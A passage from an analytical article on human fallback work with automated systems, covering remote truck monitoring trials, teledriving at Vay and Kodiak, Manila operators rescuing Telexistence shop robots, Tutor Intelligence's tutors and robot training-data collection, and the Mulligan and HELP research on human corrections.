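| Road works delay the trucks, with no alert | Nothing | Slightly higher |
| A truck cannot tell whether a puddle is safe | Drive it through and hand back control | Low |
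| A bathtub blocks part of the road | Allow the truck to cross the side line | Low |
| A truck stops near the loading docks | Drive it to the right dock | Slightly higher |
| A truck's sensors fail and it slows down | Order a safe stop | Fairly low, but varied |

None of the differences between events was statistically significant. In interviews, people said that driving to the dock was stressful because they could not see enough around the truck. Other camera views were available, but only on the screens at the first desk. The road works were hard to diagnose because the system gave no alert and showed only a growing delay in a list.

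The most important finding for blended jobs is that participants treated changes of role as a natural part of the work. The researchers had expected these changes to take effort, or at least time, and the people running the test also thought they went more easily than expected. Workload seemed to come from the problems themselves, not from moving between desks.

This is good news for employers, but the evidence is limited. The researchers relied on comments and observation and did not time the switches. Every participant did both roles, so there is no comparison group. Participants also switched between parts of a single job, with the same ten trucks in front of them, whereas someone who interrupts a recording session with a warehouse robot to rescue a truck has to change tasks, machines and surroundings at once.

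Several participants missed alerts, some of which disappeared from the top of the screen after a few seconds. Participants wanted the system to rank alerts so they would know when to switch tasks, and any operator with routine work would need the same. Several thought one person could monitor ten trucks as long as nothing else was going on, but participants also worried about more than one truck getting into trouble at once.

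Some participants were bored within an hour and a half, even though they had a continuous routine task, keeping the trucks evenly spaced. Several expected the job to become boring in the long run. Routine work that consists mainly of watching a screen and making small adjustments may therefore not keep people engaged. The interviews also suggested that some participants had a low workload because they accepted whatever the system proposed. An operator who just approves the system's path around an obstacle, such as a bathtub, gets hardly any practice at finding a path.

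### Remote driving as a daily job

Some companies already employ people to drive by remote control all day. Vay, a Berlin company, has run a commercial service in Las Vegas since January 2024, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. Its employees sit at a rig much like a video game's and deliver rental cars to customers (Popular Science, *What is teledriving?*). Herger filmed a Vay car in Las Vegas in September 2026 (*Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas*, 2026).

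These drivers get the constant practice that a specialist waiting for requests lacks. Vay describes a future in which software handles routine driving, such as following a lane or crawling through traffic, and remote drivers take over in difficult places such as crowded junctions. It also says that they can act as safety drivers for its automated system, and that every remote drive produces data for training the software. This fallback duty is a plan, and there is no public evidence that the people delivering cars in Las Vegas do it yet.

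If Vay carries out the plan, its drivers will lose their easy driving first, much as crane operators lost the truck landings. Current drivers would start with plenty of recent experience, but new recruits would lack it unless Vay kept some ordinary deliveries for them.

Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, already comes closer to combining routine and exceptional work in one job. Transport Topics' *Kodiak Robotics Teams Up With Remote Driving Specialist Vay* reports that Kodiak's own staff use Vay's driving stations to drive its trucks remotely at low speed in clearly defined situations. These include routine tasks, such as entering or leaving a customer's site, and exceptional ones, such as dealing with police or firefighters who have stopped a truck. Fleet Maintenance's *Kodiak, Vay partner on Assisted Autonomy operations* adds that each driver holds a commercial licence and that Kodiak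 uses the technology to start and end truck trips at customers' sites.

The routine work here is driving the same truck with the same controls the driver would use in an emergency, so it should preserve at least the driver's vehicle-handling skills. It is also fairly easy to interrupt. A driver moving slowly through a customer's yard can usually stop the truck and answer another call, while a Vay driver in city traffic would first have to find somewhere safe to leave the car.

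## Shop robots in Japan watched from Manila

Kodiak's drivers stay in practice by doing routine driving as well as rescues. The operators who look after Tokyo's shelf-stocking robots stay in practice through rescues alone, because the robots fail often and the operators share the calls for help.

Telexistence, a Tokyo company founded in 2017, makes robot arms that restock drinks in the chilled back rooms of convenience stores. Its partner in Manila, Astro Robotics, employs the people who watch the robots day and night. Most of what is known about their work comes from an October 2025 report by the news site Rest of World, the opening of which is reprinted by Human Progress. About 60 workers monitored and controlled robots in over 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops. When a robot dropped a can, a worker put on a virtual-reality headset and used joysticks to recover it. Outsource Accelerator's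 *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which retells the report, adds that each worker manages up to 50 robots and that the robots falter about 4 per cent of the time.

Telexistence explained how control passes from software to an operator when it installed an early version of its robot in November 2021. The software normally works out where to grip each drink and how to move it to the shelf. If restocking fails because something unexpected has changed, the system switches to a remote mode and an operator drives the arm over the internet. According to NVIDIA, whose chips run the robots, one of the onboard AI models recognises drinks that have fallen over. Operators therefore probably don't have to spot most failures themselves, and the job depends more on handling skill than on vigilance.

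### What 4 per cent could mean

If each robot needs a person for 4 per cent of its working time, 50 working robots need two operators full time. One worker could manage 50 robots only if most were idle or colleagues took some of the calls.

The figure could also mean 4 per cent of drinks. In 2022, NVIDIA reported that the system restocked drinks automatically more than 98 per cent of the time, which sounds like a success rate per drink. The Star's *Robot arms are replacing shelf stockers in Japan's stores* (2022) used the same 98 per cent for the share of time the robots worked without human help, so the figure was already ambiguous in 2022. It is also unclear whether the robots got worse between 2022 and 2025, since Telexistence had introduced a new model and added a second chain by then.

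If each of 300 shops restocks 1,000 drinks a day and 4 per cent of the drinks need one intervention each, there are 12,000 interventions a day. If all 60 workers share them equally, each handles 200, or one every 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

Two of these assumptions are doubtful. Sixty people don't all work every day. If each works five days a week, about 43 are there on a given day, and each handles 280 interventions. But 1,000 drinks is probably too many for an ordinary shop. NVIDIA gives that figure for a busy one, and Telexistence's estimate of about 1,000 was for a shop inside a government ministry in central Tokyo. According to The Robot Report, each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day, so some shops presumably have far less restocking than others.

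Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, another retelling, gives a lower, direct count of about 50 interventions in an eight-hour shift, each lasting up to five minutes. The article doesn't specify whether the count is for one worker or the whole office, but it is almost certainly for one worker. Fifty interventions would take at most 250 minutes, which one person could manage alone, so Astro would hardly need 60 people if the whole office had only 50 a shift.

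| Basis of the estimate | Interventions per worker per shift | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of 1,000 drinks per shop, five-day week | 280 | 1.7 minutes |
| 4% of 1,000 drinks per shop, all 60 present daily | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2% of 1,000 drinks per shop, all 60 present daily | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| Count in Holistic News | About 50 | 9.6 minutes |

The count of 50 is consistent with either meaning of 4 per cent. With 43 people at work, it comes to about seven interventions per shop each day. That is 4 per cent of the drinks if a typical shop restocks about 180 a day, and 4 per cent of the time if each robot works about 15 hours a day and every rescue takes the full five minutes. Telexistence could settle the question by publishing the number of interventions per robot.

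An employer can decide how to design such a job without knowing the answer. Even on the lowest estimate, an operator gets a call about every ten minutes and may spend up to 52 per cent of the shift acting on a robot. The Manila workers do have fallback duty, but their job is very different from that of a specialist who waits half the night for a truck to need help.

### Pooling in place of added work

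Astro's staffing shows how pooling produces this steady work. If 60 people each work five eight-hour shifts a week and together cover every hour of the day, about 14 are on duty on average. Each operator on duty then covers about 21 robots, though there are only five robots for each operator employed. The reported maximum of 50 robots per operator may apply at quiet hours.

At 50 interventions per operator per shift, each robot needs help a little over twice in eight hours. An operator assigned to one robot would wait more than three hours between calls. Sharing the fleet cuts that wait to ten minutes without adding other kinds of tasks.

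The practice is also relevant to rescues, unlike checking cabins or planning a container yard, because an operator in Manila who rights a fallen bottle uses the same robot and controls as in the hardest rescue. Where failures are this frequent, an employer has little reason to add routine work, which would mostly make the robots wait longer for help.

This arrangement suits shelf-stocking particularly well because a fallen can is harmless if left for a few minutes. When several robots stop at once, operators can help them one after another. Telexistence can therefore keep its operators fairly busy, while a company that rescues cars from live traffic needs to keep more people free.

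Low wages also help. Outsource Accelerator puts the workers' pay at roughly $250 to $315 a month, about what a call center agent earns. For 60 workers and 300 shops, that is between $50 and $63 per shop per month, before the cost of the office, equipment and management. Telexistence had earlier tried hiring in Japan. SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted, wages start at 1,450 yen per hour* (2022) describes its advertisement for part-time pilots who would each operate several robots remotely. By December 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work*, Astro had more than thirty employees controlling robots in Japan and was still in a pilot phase. An employer paying Japanese wages would have a stronger reason to give each operator more robots, which would increase each operator's workload.

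### Putting the headset on fifty times a day

That load is the main drawback. Rowel Atienza, a machine learning professor at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly putting on the goggles can be exhausting. Holistic News relays the argument that wearers are suddenly cut off from the room and feel as if they are somewhere else, perhaps at a different height, which can cause accidents. Outsource Accelerator also lists cybersickness, the nausea and dizziness that virtual reality can cause, among the job's risks.

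These concerns are reasonable, but they come from observers, and neither retelling quotes an operator or reports how many have felt ill. Vay's drivers steer remotely for far longer at a stretch, but they look at ordinary screens and don't have to enter and leave a virtual scene for every small problem.

At 200 interventions a shift, an operator would have to put the headset on every 2.4 minutes and would probably leave it on. That would avoid the repeated transitions but make it harder to watch the other robots. An employer could instead let operators clear several waiting calls in one headset session, though some robots would then stay stopped for longer. Another option would be to let operators fix the simplest problems from a normal screen.

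Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, said such workers had gone from losing their job to a machine to "becoming the watcher of the machine doing the work". Judging by these numbers, he understates how much they do by hand. Picking up dozens of fallen drinks a day can still become dull, even when each needs some dexterity. If the overload theories of vigilance are right, operators may also get worse towards the end of a shift, however busy they are. Telexistence could easily check this by comparing how long the first and last rescues of each shift take.

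### Records that take away the easy calls

This work may become less plentiful. In June 2025, Telexistence announced a partnership with Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops general-purpose models for controlling robots. Telexistence supplies robots working in shops and records of its operators' teleoperation. Physical Intelligence trains models on data from the shops so that the robots can recover from errors by themselves. The companies then plan to put the improved models into the robots, collect new records and train again. Their example of an error that was hard to handle automatically is a drink that has rolled over inside the display shelf, similar to the dropped can in the Rest of World report.

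Records of rescues are useful for training because they show how a person handles situations that the robot can't handle itself. A recording of a person placing an upright bottle shows little about what to do with one wedged sideways behind another. Physical Intelligence describes a general method, called Recap, that trains a robot first on demonstrations, then on human corrections and finally on its own experience. The company says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. It may train the drinks robots differently, but rescues from Manila are the sort of correction that Recap uses.

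Telexistence set out to use remote operators only for work that AI could not yet handle, chief executive Jin Tomioka explains in *AIロボット社会実装の現在地*, an interview published by Globis Capital Partners, one of the company's investors. Tomioka thinks robot makers who insist on full automation from the start have great difficulty building a business. Telexistence also has a direct financial reason to automate more of the operators' work, because FamilyMart pays it a monthly fee that covers the remote workers, and the fee presumably doesn't rise each time an operator has to deal with a dropped can.

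The most common failures will probably be automated first, because they supply the most records and automating them saves the most labour. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator gets 50 calls per shift, of which 40 are for drinks that have rolled over and ten are for a mixture of rarer problems. Once the robots can handle rolled drinks, the operator gets only the other ten calls, or one every 48 minutes. The work is then more like true fallback duty, and the operator no longer gets the easy repetitions that kept them in practice with the controls.

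Telexistence could restore the old pace by giving each operator five times as many robots. The 50 calls would then all be of the rarer kind, which would be harder work but better practice for difficult rescues than the operators get today. Only about three people would need to be on watch instead of 14, and new recruits would have no simple rescues to learn on.

Pooling can compensate in this way only while the fleet produces enough calls. At the reported rate, 14 operators on watch handle about 700 interventions per shift. If the company always wants at least two people on watch, each with 50 calls per shift, failures can fall by about 85 per cent before there are too few calls. After that it has to add robots, leave the operators idle or give them other work. A larger fleet could absorb a bigger fall, so a small robot company will probably run short of calls well before a large one with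 equally reliable machines.

The company could slow the loss of practice by reserving for operators a few rescues that the software could manage. Five a shift would take an operator at most 25 minutes, and a new recruit could do more. Delays matter so little in a back room that the shop would hardly be affected. The company would have to resist counting these rescues as waste.

There is little evidence yet of how much the agreement has reduced the work. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, which covers a project timed for a May 2026 robotics show, still reports over 300 deployed robots. Neither partner seems to have published an intervention rate since the new training began. If the fleet has stayed the same size while the models have improved, operators should already be getting fewer calls each, unless Astro has reduced its staff.

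New robots may create work for operators to replace some of what is lost. Telexistence has been trying its drinks robot in some 7-Eleven shops in Tokyo, and it hopes to put a humanoid into the chain's shops in 2029 (Telexistence, 2025). AWS describes humanoids under development that scan goods at the till, pack bags and pick items from shelves. In one test of a new kind of control model for these robots, the best version picked up a block of the right colour in only 45 per cent of simulated attempts. That was an early trial on a different task, so it does not show how soon the drinks robots will manage alone. But robots starting a new job tend to need a lot of help, and experienced operators could move to them as the older robots need less.

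The humanoids also need data collected by teleoperation before they start working in a shop. As rescues become less frequent, an operator could collect some of it between calls.

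## Remote tutors who rescue customers' robots and collect training data

Tutor Intelligence, a robot maker in Watertown, Massachusetts, pays people to free customers' robots when they get stuck. It also pays people to drive robots by hand so that the recordings can train its software. If the same people took turns at both, nobody would have to spend a whole shift waiting for calls. Tutor could work this way, but it isn't clear whether it does. Recording demonstrations would probably keep operators good at handling a robot, but would help them much less to work out what has gone wrong.

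### Who answers the calls

Tutor's main product is Cassie, a one-armed robot that stacks boxes on pallets. *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Cassie can move up to 14 boxes a minute and that customers pay $14 to $18 an hour for it. *Tutor Intelligence raises $75M from a16z for robots paid by the hour* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tutor charges for some robots by the pick instead. Tutor earns nothing from these robots while they are stuck, so it has a direct reason to rescue them quickly.

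Tutor Intelligence calls its rescuers "tutors". Chief executive Josh Gruenstein describes their work in Automated Warehouse's *Tutor Intelligence gets Series A to scale warehouse robot fleet*. When a robot meets a situation it hasn't handled before, it goes into an error state, and a tutor on call gets it moving again. The company also learns from the rescue, much as Telexistence does with its drinks robots. Its first robot at a customer's site, a perfume company in New Jersey, was entirely remote-controlled. Within two or three years, tutors went from constantly operating customers' robots to waiting for errors.

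In April 2026, Tutor started what it calls a data factory, where 100 two-armed robots named Sonny practise picking up small goods such as bottles of hand lotion. When Manufacturing Dive toured it a few days later, most of the robots were failing at their tasks. Demaitre counts 45 to 50 tutors in Mexico and the Philippines who supervise the robots, along with staff on site. Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reports another ten in Boston. That is roughly two robots for each tutor employed, but the number of tutors on duty at any moment is unknown.

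It is unclear from Tutor's job notices and Gruenstein's interviews whether the same people do both jobs, though the notices suggest separate teams. Tutor Intelligence's *Robot Operator*, from November 2024, describes people in Watertown who instruct robots through a web portal, take customers' support calls and learn to diagnose faults. It doesn't mention data collection, but the data factory did not exist yet. A year later, Tutor Intelligence's *Service & Support Operations Manager* (2025) advertised for someone to lead the robot operators. Tutor Intelligence's *Data Operations Lead* (2026) is for a different manager, who would lead more than 50 people generating data on the in-house robots, and it doesn't mention customers' robots. Having two managers makes rotation less likely, but a small company can easily lend people from one team to the other.

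The 2024 notice lists the operators' shifts in Watertown: 6:30 am to 3:30 pm, 3 pm to 11 pm and 11 pm to 7 am, with a fourth from 11 am to 7 pm that covers weekends. The day shift overlaps by half an hour with the shifts before and after it. The plant operators Bainbridge described spent about that long getting a feel for the process before they took over. The evening and night shifts don't overlap, so the night operator starts without knowing what has been happening unless the records show it. The notices don't list hours for the tutors abroad.

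The night shift looks like the best candidate for rotation, because customers probably run fewer packing lines then and Tutor has a hundred robots of its own that can work at any hour.

However, data work at Tutor may not be entirely hands-on. The company says its in-house robots generate thousands of hours of data a week. Fifty people working 40 hours each work only 2,000 hours in total, so some of them probably look after several robots that run by themselves. A rescuer who rotated into that job might still be watching robots.

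Tutor may not need rotation soon, because a growing fleet produces more calls. The company launched a second generation of robots in September 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Tutor Intelligence launches second-generation intelligent warehouse robotics*). In November, Gruenstein said it could hardly build robots fast enough.

### How a recording trains a robot

In a demonstration, a person controls the robot through a whole task. *Mulligan* recorded 15 frames a second, each pairing the robot's view of the scene with the movement that followed. At this stage, training only teaches the control model to copy the operator, adjusting it until it produces a similar movement when it gets a similar view.

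In a correction, the robot starts the task by itself and the person takes over when it makes a mistake. Each frame has a tag showing who was in control, so the researchers could train the model on the person's movements and leave out the robot's mistake.

A recorded correction is useful for teaching a robot to recover from a mistake, such as by picking up a part it dropped, but it doesn't show how to avoid the mistake. In such cases, the *Mulligan* operator finished the rescue, put everything back and demonstrated the whole task from the same starting point. On a task that involved putting a pen into a tight holder, robots trained with these extra demonstrations succeeded 38 per cent of the time after one round, against 14 per cent without them, but the gap had closed by the next round.

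Failed runs are useful too. The researchers trained a second model on every run, successful or not, to estimate how well a given movement would turn out. The robot then generated several candidate movements and made the one with the highest estimate:

chosen movement = the candidate a for which Q(s, a) is largest

Here s is the current situation and Q(s, a) is the estimated value of making movement a in it. In simulation, however, adding the robot's own successes to the movements it imitated lowered its success rate by 3.4 percentage points. Human recordings were therefore still useful after the robot had learned to succeed fairly often by itself.

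Tutor seems to follow a similar cycle. In *Want to see 100 humanoid robots learning how to work?*, Gruenstein tells Koetsier that the company starts with demonstrations, lets the robots try while people supervise and give feedback, and then repeats the process. RoboPapers' *Ep#85* also mentions teleoperated data and interventions by the company's teleoperators. This matters for fallback duty because an operator who corrects a robot is already rescuing it on a small scale.

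### The trouble with fifty different operators

A control model learns best when people do similar things in similar situations. Suppose two tutors reach for the same bottle along the same path, one at 10 centimeters a second and the other at 20. At 15 frames a second, the first tutor's gripper moves about 0.7 centimeters between frames and the second's about 1.3. The camera view is the same in both recordings, but the movement to copy is twice as large in one. A model that averages the two will move at a speed neither tutor used and may close the gripper at the wrong time.

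Tutor deals with this through "velocity normalization", which Demaitre describes as aligning the speed profiles of different teleoperators' demonstrations before training. In effect, this would speed up slow recordings and slow down fast ones until they match. It makes it easier to combine the work of fifty people in several countries, but it cannot change the path someone took or how they held the bottle.

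Robots also learn other habits from their operators. Zhengzheng, who teleoperates robots for a company in Beijing, is one of five people interviewed in TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, published in October 2026. Zhengzheng sometimes accidentally closes the gripper on nothing, and the trained robots now twitch their grippers too. Some colleagues started each recording with the arms a little too high, and the robots picked that up as well.

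Rotation makes this problem worse. An employer could get the same number of recorded hours from a dozen full-time collectors or from about a hundred rescue operators who each record for an hour a day. Using rescue operators puts far more people's habits into the data, and each operator has less practice at recording. Differences in how operators move presumably don't make the data more useful, unlike differences in objects and rooms. An employer who cares mainly about the data therefore has a good reason to prefer full-time collectors.

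On the other hand, an employer could use the recordings to measure each operator's skill regularly, which is hard to do from rare rescues. If someone who used to complete nine attempts in ten starts completing only seven, they may be tired or out of practice, and the company can find out before a customer notices.

### Eight hours of pouring coffee

Fernando Flores works for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells movement data to robot makers. He can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He said that the repetition can cause some discomfort and that the movements become "second nature after a while". But he said the work takes critical thinking, and he makes the task harder for the robot by moving the mug and changing what is on the counter.

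Zhengzheng's account is similar. The job runs from 9:30 am to 6:30 pm, with 15 minutes' rest after every 45 minutes of work. Each towel or box takes less than two minutes to fold, and 200 recordings of an easy task can fill an afternoon. Stuffing a soft pillow into its case is much harder, and a difficult task can take a week to record. Zhengzheng finds the repetition dull and passes the time with music and conversation, but after more than six months still thinks the job is cool and enjoys seeing the robots fold towels by themselves.

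The other accounts in the article are gloomier, but most of them are about a different job, collecting movement data in ways that are cheaper than teleoperation. A collector can hold a pair of grippers shaped like a robot's and do the task directly, or wear a camera while doing housework. Neither method involves controlling a robot, so neither would give a rescue operator practice at it.

| Person interviewed | Main method | Controls a robot? | How long they stayed |
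|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Sun, Shanxi | Hand-held grippers and headset | No | Left after a month |
| Zhengzheng, Beijing | Teleoperation with a headset | Yes | More than six months so far |
| Li Zhe, Guangzhou | Headset, later with a glove | No | Some months, part-time |
| Xiao Ran, Chongqing | Head camera at home | No | Just over a month so far |
| Song Yu, Jiangsu (team leader) | Mostly cameras | Seldom | More than six months so far |

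Xiao Sun earned 120 yuan (about $18) for an eight-hour day shift. The company wanted at least three hours of usable recordings a day and an accuracy of 85 per cent, and it paid bonuses to the workers with the most usable hours each month. Holding up the grippers made Xiao Sun's shoulders, wrists and neck ache, and many colleagues left within two weeks. Xiao Ran also used grippers but gave them up after less than three weeks, and now makes beds with a camera on, about 50 times a day. Li Zhe collected data for months without seeing a robot at work.

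In these interviews, the people who left quickly mostly worked with handheld grippers, and the only full-time teleoperator stayed. One person is too few to show a trend, and people who hated teleoperation may have left before they could be interviewed. Song Yu says some members of the team left because the headsets they used for teleoperation made them dizzy. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) relays a fairly bleak account of a Shanghai company where hundreds of young workers spend their days in headsets and exoskeletons.

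Nobody seems to have measured how attentive collectors are. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' minds wandered much less when they flew by hand, which suggests that continuous control holds attention. But those pilots were flying an unfamiliar route for a few hours. A person who has practiced pouring coffee until it is automatic can probably do it while thinking about something else.

All of these people also collected data for most of the working day, while a rescue operator on rotation might do it for an hour or two. Folding towels for an hour could be a welcome change from watching an empty screen, but an operator who did it for seven hours might be too tired to handle an emergency in the eighth.

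The teleoperated part of this work may also shrink. Rest of World calls teleoperation costly and slow, and reports that developers have moved quickly this year to video from cameras worn by people doing ordinary chores. The online retailer JD.com plans to recruit as many as 600,000 people for its data collection. If such video is good enough, employers will have less reason to pay for the teleoperated collection that keeps rescuers in practice.

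### What would carry over to a rescue

Zhengzheng's description of getting a feel for the machine is the best evidence that skill gained from demonstrations is useful in rescues. The arm can reach only certain angles, so some movements fail with the palm facing one way and work easily with it turned over. Zhengzheng says that reading the documentation doesn't teach this. An operator needs the same knowledge to lift a crushed box out of a corner, and an hour of demonstrations a day would probably preserve it.

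At Tutor, collecting training data is imperfect practice for rescuing customers' robots. Sonny uses the same arm hardware and sensors as Cassie, but it has two arms and picks up small goods, while Cassie has one and lifts boxes of up to 50 pounds. The controls may differ too. According to the 2024 notice, operators instruct customers' robots through a web portal, whereas the data factory's tutors control the arms directly. Hours of steering an arm would not much help someone who rescues robots by selecting options on a web page. The two jobs should become more alike once Tutor puts Sonny robots into customers' buildings, which Gruenstein hoped to begin doing by the end of 2026.

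Network delay is easier to reproduce. A tutor in Manila has roughly the same delay when teaching a robot in Watertown as when rescuing one in Utah. Staff who practise beside the robots have almost no delay, so an employer should probably add some artificially.

Collecting training data and rescuing a robot differ most in how they begin. A collector knows the task, has usually arranged the objects and can start when ready. Someone rescuing a palletising robot first has to find out what happened, perhaps with a customer on the phone. The rescuer also can't delete a mistake, whereas Flores deletes the record when he spills coffee. A slow rescue takes five minutes, in which a Cassie working at full speed would have stacked 70 boxes. Demonstrations give no practice in diagnosis, and the experiments with airline pilots suggest that practice at control does little to improve it.

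Encord's standard for good data excludes some of the practice most relevant to rescues. Flores says that more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds make a recording unusable, but a rescue may well start after the robot has made three mistakes in a row. Operators who collect only clean demonstrations repeatedly practise the ordinary version of the task and discard the rest.

Corrections are better preparation, because the operator has to notice that something is wrong and take over partway through the task. The data factory could provide many of them. Tutor says that a problem one robot would take eight hours to encounter shows up within five minutes when all 100 robots run the same software. A tutor with two robots would see it only about once every four hours. But the company could send each case to whichever operator most needed the practice, and that person could then handle a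 rare failure every five minutes.

Urgency would still be missing, but an employer could add a little. For instance, a supervisor could call a tutor away from a demonstration, without explanation, to help a training robot placed in an awkward position, and time the response. Comparing operators who had spent a month collecting data with others who had spent it waiting for calls would show how much skill carries over from data collection to rescues. No one appears to have run such a test.

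### Collecting data during paid work

Employers can record training data during paid jobs instead of in separate practice sessions, and some already do. Gatsby, a cleaning service, used a teleoperator in Mexico to clean a home in San Francisco, and its co-founder says starting early gives it more training. In Beijing, a customer paid 149 yuan for three hours with a household robot, which took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing. A human housekeeper came along and did most of the chores.

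*Mulligan* tested a more orderly version in a laboratory, where the operator and the learning robot together completed 98 per cent of runs, so a customer would have received nearly perfect service while the robot was still learning. On the hardest task, fitting a cable into two clips, the robots alone succeeded in at most about a third of tests in any round, but with the operator's help they completed every run in the last round of data collection.

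But the researchers note that when the starting positions were random, the operator became "increasingly passive" as the robot improved, so they chose the positions instead. In one case, a quarter of the possible positions accounted for 95 per cent of the failures, so they started many runs from positions where the robot had just failed and others from positions it had not yet tried. They also added the full demonstrations that followed some rescues.

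The paper's counts of training frames show how this affected the operator's share of the work.

| Task | Random starts: first round | Random starts: last round | Targeted starts: first round | Targeted starts: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen into holder | 21% | 12% | 39% | 18% |
| Nut onto peg | 30% | 12% | 54% | 17% |
| Cable into clips | 44% | 35% | 49% | 46% |

The operator's share still fell with targeted starts, but it stayed higher than with random starts on every task. Nearly all of the difference came from the added demonstrations. Averaged over all rounds, robots trained on the targeted data also succeeded 6 to 12 percentage points more often than those trained on data from random starts. The employer would get both a better robot and a busier operator from the same number of runs.

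This is still weak evidence about a paid job. The lead researcher collected most of the data himself, sitting near the robot and placing the objects by hand before each run. He had good reason to stay interested, and he never waited long, since a typical demonstration took 10 to 19 seconds. The researchers did not measure attention or fatigue. One person also watched one robot throughout, which would be hard to afford with Cassie, because Tutor offered operators $20 to $23 an hour in a 2024 notice, more than a customer pays for an hour of the robot.

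A company also can't choose the starting position on a customer's packing line, because it doesn't control how the boxes arrive. But after the tutor frees a customer's robot, staff in Watertown could set up the same arrangement of boxes, and the tutor could then demonstrate the correct way to stack them. The tutor would practise handling a real failure again while it was fresh, without keeping the customer waiting, and the company would get the most useful kind of recording. This would be a good use of quiet hours if Tutor kept a few robots of the customers' type.

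### Leaving a recording when a robot calls

Short demonstrations suit on-call operators fairly well because they are easy to interrupt. An operator folding a towel can finish the attempt within two minutes or abandon it and lose one recording, which collectors routinely do anyway. An operator handling a pot of hot coffee has to put it down before responding to a call. Long tasks, such as those involving pillowcases, are less suitable and should probably go to operators who are not on call.

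Pay could undermine this arrangement. Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 an hour for training data, so a company like it loses money whenever a collector stops to help a robot. Xiao Sun's daily minimum and monthly ranking would also penalise anyone who took many calls. An employer who combines the two jobs needs to exclude rescue time from the quota, or operators will learn to leave a robot stuck until they finish the task they are recording.

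Encord may soon face this choice. Co-founder Ulrik Hansen said in June 2026 that within three months the company would open a teleoperation center, in the same building where Flores pours coffee, with operators who would take over when robots make mistakes. If the data collectors worked there too, they could switch between the two jobs during a shift. But Hansen also said Encord could later move teleoperation somewhere cheaper, abroad or in the Midwest, which would separate the rescuers from the robots they might otherwise practise on.

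## Two specialists for twelve robots: the case for separate roles

Encord may end up giving data collection and rescues to the same people. In *HELP*, a July 2026 system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, two people with separate roles instead look after twelve robots in training. The teleoperator only drives robots that are in trouble. The floor operator watches all twelve, decides which need the teleoperator, and puts the objects back between attempts.

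The researchers give good reasons for separating the roles. But the arrangement keeps both people busy partly because the robots fail so often, and they did not compare it with having two people who each did both jobs.

### One takeover from start to finish

The robots practise laboratory chores, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator or moving test tubes between racks. A central server runs the control model and sends each robot a short series of movements at a time.

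Suppose a robot is lowering a test tube and is about to miss the hole. The floor operator sees this and presses a key on the portable keyboard to raise an alert. A second model, which continually predicts whether a robot needs a takeover, can also raise the alert. The robot discards any movements it has not yet made and waits. The teleoperator, who stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset, gets a notification and that robot's camera view in the headset. The robot follows the headset's commands once they start to arrive.

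If the network briefly loses a command, the robot's control model estimates what the teleoperator was about to do and uses that instead. If the interruption lasts too long, the robot holds still until commands return.

The teleoperator then finishes the attempt instead of handing the robot back halfway. When the attempt ends, the robot locks in place so that the floor operator can safely reset the scene, and the control model starts again from the beginning. This makes the handover easier because nobody has to return control of a moving robot.

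The floor operator also chooses how to reset the scene and can place objects in positions where the robots tend to fail, much as *Mulligan* did.

### Why the researchers split the work

Training a good teleoperator often takes weeks or even months, according to *HELP*. In the test-tube task, teleoperators must learn to slow down for the insertion and to lift the arm high enough for the tube to clear the hole. They must also do this the same way every time, because the robots copy their habits. A single specialist has only one set of habits, whereas Tutor has to even out the speeds of about fifty people. With separate roles, the employer also has to train only one of the two people to this standard.

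One operator's habits may be too narrow to train on, though. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training fleets of up to 96 robots on tasks such as folding clothes and packing phones. On the three harder tasks, training on corrections from a single robot could make the control model worse. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour. They varied both together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

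The floor operator's knowledge is another reason for the split. Someone who watches twelve robots all day sees the same mistakes recur and learns when the control model is likely to fail, while a teleoperator in a headset sees one robot at a time. The floor operator also acts on the process, by setting up each scene and seeing what the robot does with it, and Bainbridge thought that people learn a process mainly by acting on it.

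The researchers also don't want teleoperators to switch between tasks. A teleoperator who had to reset scenes would keep taking off the headset and walking between robots, and would have less attention left for driving.

### How much the division of labour contributed

After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts on four tasks. They completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before.

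Some of this improvement came from software called VLAC-CUT, which cuts recordings of the robots' own attempts into segments. It keeps segments in which the robot makes progress or recovers from a mistake, and discards those in which the robot does nothing useful or causes a failure. To measure the effect, the researchers trained two versions of the control model, which started each round from the same point. Both were trained on the original demonstrations and the teleoperator's recoveries, but only one was also trained on the kept segments.

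| Task | Success before training | First round, recoveries only | First round, with software | Last round, with software | Final tasks per hour, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker into refrigerator | 20% | 35% | 45% | 80% | 4.2 times |
| Plate into reader | 30% | 40% | 45% | 90% | 3.2 times |
| Test tubes between racks | 35% | 45% | 55% | 95% | 2.6 times |
| Beaker onto stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | 90% (only one round) | 1.7 times |

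In the first round, recoveries alone raised the success rate by an average of 12.5 percentage points, and recoveries plus software raised it by about 24, so the software accounted for nearly half of the gain. In the second round, which covered three of the tasks, the software accounted for over 60 per cent of the gain.

Every success rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 attempts per test, so any single difference could be due to chance. But the version with software did better in all seven comparisons. It also had 100 to 334 more segments to learn from each time, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data rather than the cutting.

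The remaining gain came from the teleoperator's corrections, which might have been just as useful if the same person had also reset the scenes. Both versions used the same two roles and twelve robots. The researchers did not try giving two people six robots each and having them do both jobs, so their results don't show whether specialists do better.

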